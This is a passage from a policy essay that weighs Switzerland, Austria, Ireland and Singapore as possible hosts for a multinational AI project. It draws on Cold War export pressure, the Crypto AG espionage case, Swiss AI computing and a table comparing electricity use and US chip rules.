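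Later that year the Swiss government set its conditions for joining CERN, publicly demanding strict neutrality within months of privately giving up part of its own. Some Soviet officials doubted Switzerland's neutrality in 1955, and the private concession, which they could not have known about, would have strengthened their case.

In 1951 the United States held back goods that Swiss industry needed, and Switzerland gave way within months, without the United States having to threaten force. This should worry the members of an AI project, because the same method would work very well today. A Swiss AI site would depend on American chips even more heavily than Swiss industry depended on those goods.

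Still, Switzerland gave up very little under the agreement. Trade with the East was not important to its economy, and a British official suspected that the Swiss were "genuinely anxious not to help the Russians". The Swiss also did not betray a partner or hand over anyone's property. Meeting a demand for an AI project's weights would be a much larger concession, although the pressure could also be much greater.

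Switzerland did not give in on everything. The CIA's *Switzerland*, a declassified assessment of Swiss laws on technology transfer, criticizes Bern for not allowing an American customs attaché in the country. Bern also refused to discuss particularly sensitive exports with American officials, because it considered this equivalent to joining CoCom. The assessment found few criminal prosecutions under the Swiss export controls. Because of this independence, the Americans could not be sure that their technology was staying in Switzerland, and the members of an AI project could face the same uncertainty.

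### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a company in the canton of Zug, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, many of whose governments did not want to buy them from either side in the Cold War. In February 2020 The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970 and weakened many of its machines to read customers' messages. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

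In November 2020, the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee reported that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company and that the company was exporting machines with weak encryption. The Swiss service had obtained information about the weaknesses and benefited from it. The committee judged this cooperation with the Americans lawful, but criticised the service for not telling the government, which learned of the matter only in late 2019. The committee also held that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what the company had done.

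The Crypto AG case is the closest Swiss precedent for a host tolerating a covert copy. Customers trusted the company's cipher machines partly because they were Swiss, and a great power used that trust to read their secrets. The Swiss intelligence service found out, took a share of the benefit and kept quiet for a quarter of a century. If a patron planted an agent in an AI project, a few Swiss officials might also keep quiet in return for a share of the benefit, without any minister having to decide to betray the project's members.

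In the earlier model, the host is a single decision-maker that compares its gains with its losses. At Crypto AG, the intelligence service received the gains, while the losses would have fallen on the whole country's reputation. An official who gets useful information from a foreign agency may think little about the rent and prestige his country earns as a host. The members could therefore raise V, the future value of hosting, without influencing the people who would let the copying happen.

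Detection was also poor. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 on suspicion of spying, and rumours about the machines circulated for years, but many governments went on buying them. When the truth came out, Switzerland suffered some embarrassment but kept its international organisations. In the model's terms, both d and C were low.

The comparison with Crypto AG is limited. The company's customers had bought a product from a private firm, and Switzerland had signed no treaty to protect them. They also could not inspect the algorithms properly, whereas the members of an AI project would have their own engineers in the building. But Switzerland's record does not support the idea that a neutral state will warn its guests when a friendly great power is spying on them.

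The members could require the host's intelligence service to report any suspected leak to a committee on which they all sat, much as Urenco's partners later agreed among themselves, and could make failure to report a breach of the treaty. These rules would be hard to enforce against officials who kept no records, but they would give an honest minister a reason to ask questions.

### What Switzerland offers on AI

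Switzerland's current AI policy focuses mostly on research and diplomacy. Its largest public AI machine is Alps, a supercomputer at the national centre in Lugano. Alps has more than 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which is a lot for a university system. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre in June 2025 had the computing power of 300,000 H100s, roughly thirty times as much as Alps.

Swiss researchers used Alps to train Apertus, a language model that the federal technology institutes in Zurich and Lausanne released with the national centre in September 2025. Anyone can download its weights, so the host has nothing to sell, as with the physics that CERN publishes. This openness follows the conditions that Switzerland set for CERN.

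The first premise, that the host cannot use what it holds, fits Switzerland less well than the country's size suggests. With the 10,000 advanced chips in Alps and two leading technical universities, Switzerland could run a stolen model and learn from it. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* notes that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all come to Switzerland for its talent. The host in the earlier example had an own-use value, U, of 5, and would have been tempted to copy the weights secretly, even without a buyer, if U had been above 9. Switzerland's U would surely be higher than 5.

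The diplomatic side of the policy includes the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), which the foreign ministry and the two institutes launched with other partners at Davos in January 2024. Its purpose is to give researchers in poorer countries access to computing power for projects that benefit society. The network and the 2027 summit in Geneva both give Switzerland a reputation to protect, but neither requires it to guard anything as valuable as frontier weights.

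The Swiss government has not shown much interest in hosting a larger project. In early 2025, the European Commission announced its "CERN for AI", meant mainly for EU countries. The Swiss communications ministry later told Swissinfo that it was "generally open" to cooperation, but that there were no concrete discussions about taking part or hosting.

Andrea Rizzoli, who directs an AI research institute in Lugano, told Swissinfo that Switzerland's place in the project would depend on politics and its relations with the EU. The two sides had broken off talks on a general agreement in 2021 and were negotiating again. He also pointed out that the EU already excludes non-members from some projects it considers strategic, such as those on cyber security. Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations was more hopeful, because the EU had not yet decided on locations and was planning a network of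 sites.

If the EU excluded Switzerland, it would be because the country belongs to no bloc. Not belonging to one helped Switzerland become the host of CERN, but a group of governments that wants to protect a strategic technology may prefer a host bound by the group's courts and laws.

### Austria, Ireland and Singapore

Austria is one of three other small states that could make a similar offer. Like Switzerland, it is permanently neutral. It also has a long record as a host in Vienna, and as an EU member it could join a European project without special negotiations. It has also made private arrangements with Washington. According to Jensen-Eriksen, Austrian and American officials set up a joint system in 1948 to stop strategic goods from reaching communist countries, and an American committee in Vienna monitored shipments from the United States. Austria was still under occupation then and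 had less freedom to refuse than Switzerland.

Ireland is militarily neutral and was exempt from the chip quotas of January 2025. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters there. But it has the weakest electricity supply of the four, and data centres already use more than a fifth of its power. It also has no fighter jets, so it would depend on its neighbours to defend the site from an air attack.

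Singapore is non-aligned, rich and good at running large technical projects, but it lets American warships and military aircraft use its bases. It stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because they needed so much land and power. Under the November 2026 rule, Singapore is one of the five countries where the United States sees a higher than normal risk of chips being diverted elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters can still receive chips there without a licence, but a joint project would probably have to apply for one.

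The electricity figures for these three countries are approximate and based on assumed annual consumption of 65 to 70 TWh in Austria, about 32 TWh in Ireland and 55 to 60 TWh in Singapore.

| | Switzerland | Austria | Ireland | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950-megawatt site, as a share of national electricity use | 14 per cent | About an eighth | About a quarter | About a seventh |
| 5-gigawatt site, as a share of national electricity use | 76 per cent | About two-thirds | More than the whole | About three-quarters |
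| Alliances | None; permanently neutral, outside the EU | None; permanently neutral, in the EU | None; militarily neutral, in the EU | None; non-aligned, but hosts American forces |
| US chip rule of January 2025 (withdrawn) | Quota | Quota | Exempt | Quota |
| US chip rules since November 2026 | No licence, unless the site serves companies from China or other restricted countries | Same as Switzerland | Same as Switzerland | Licence needed, except for companies with US headquarters |
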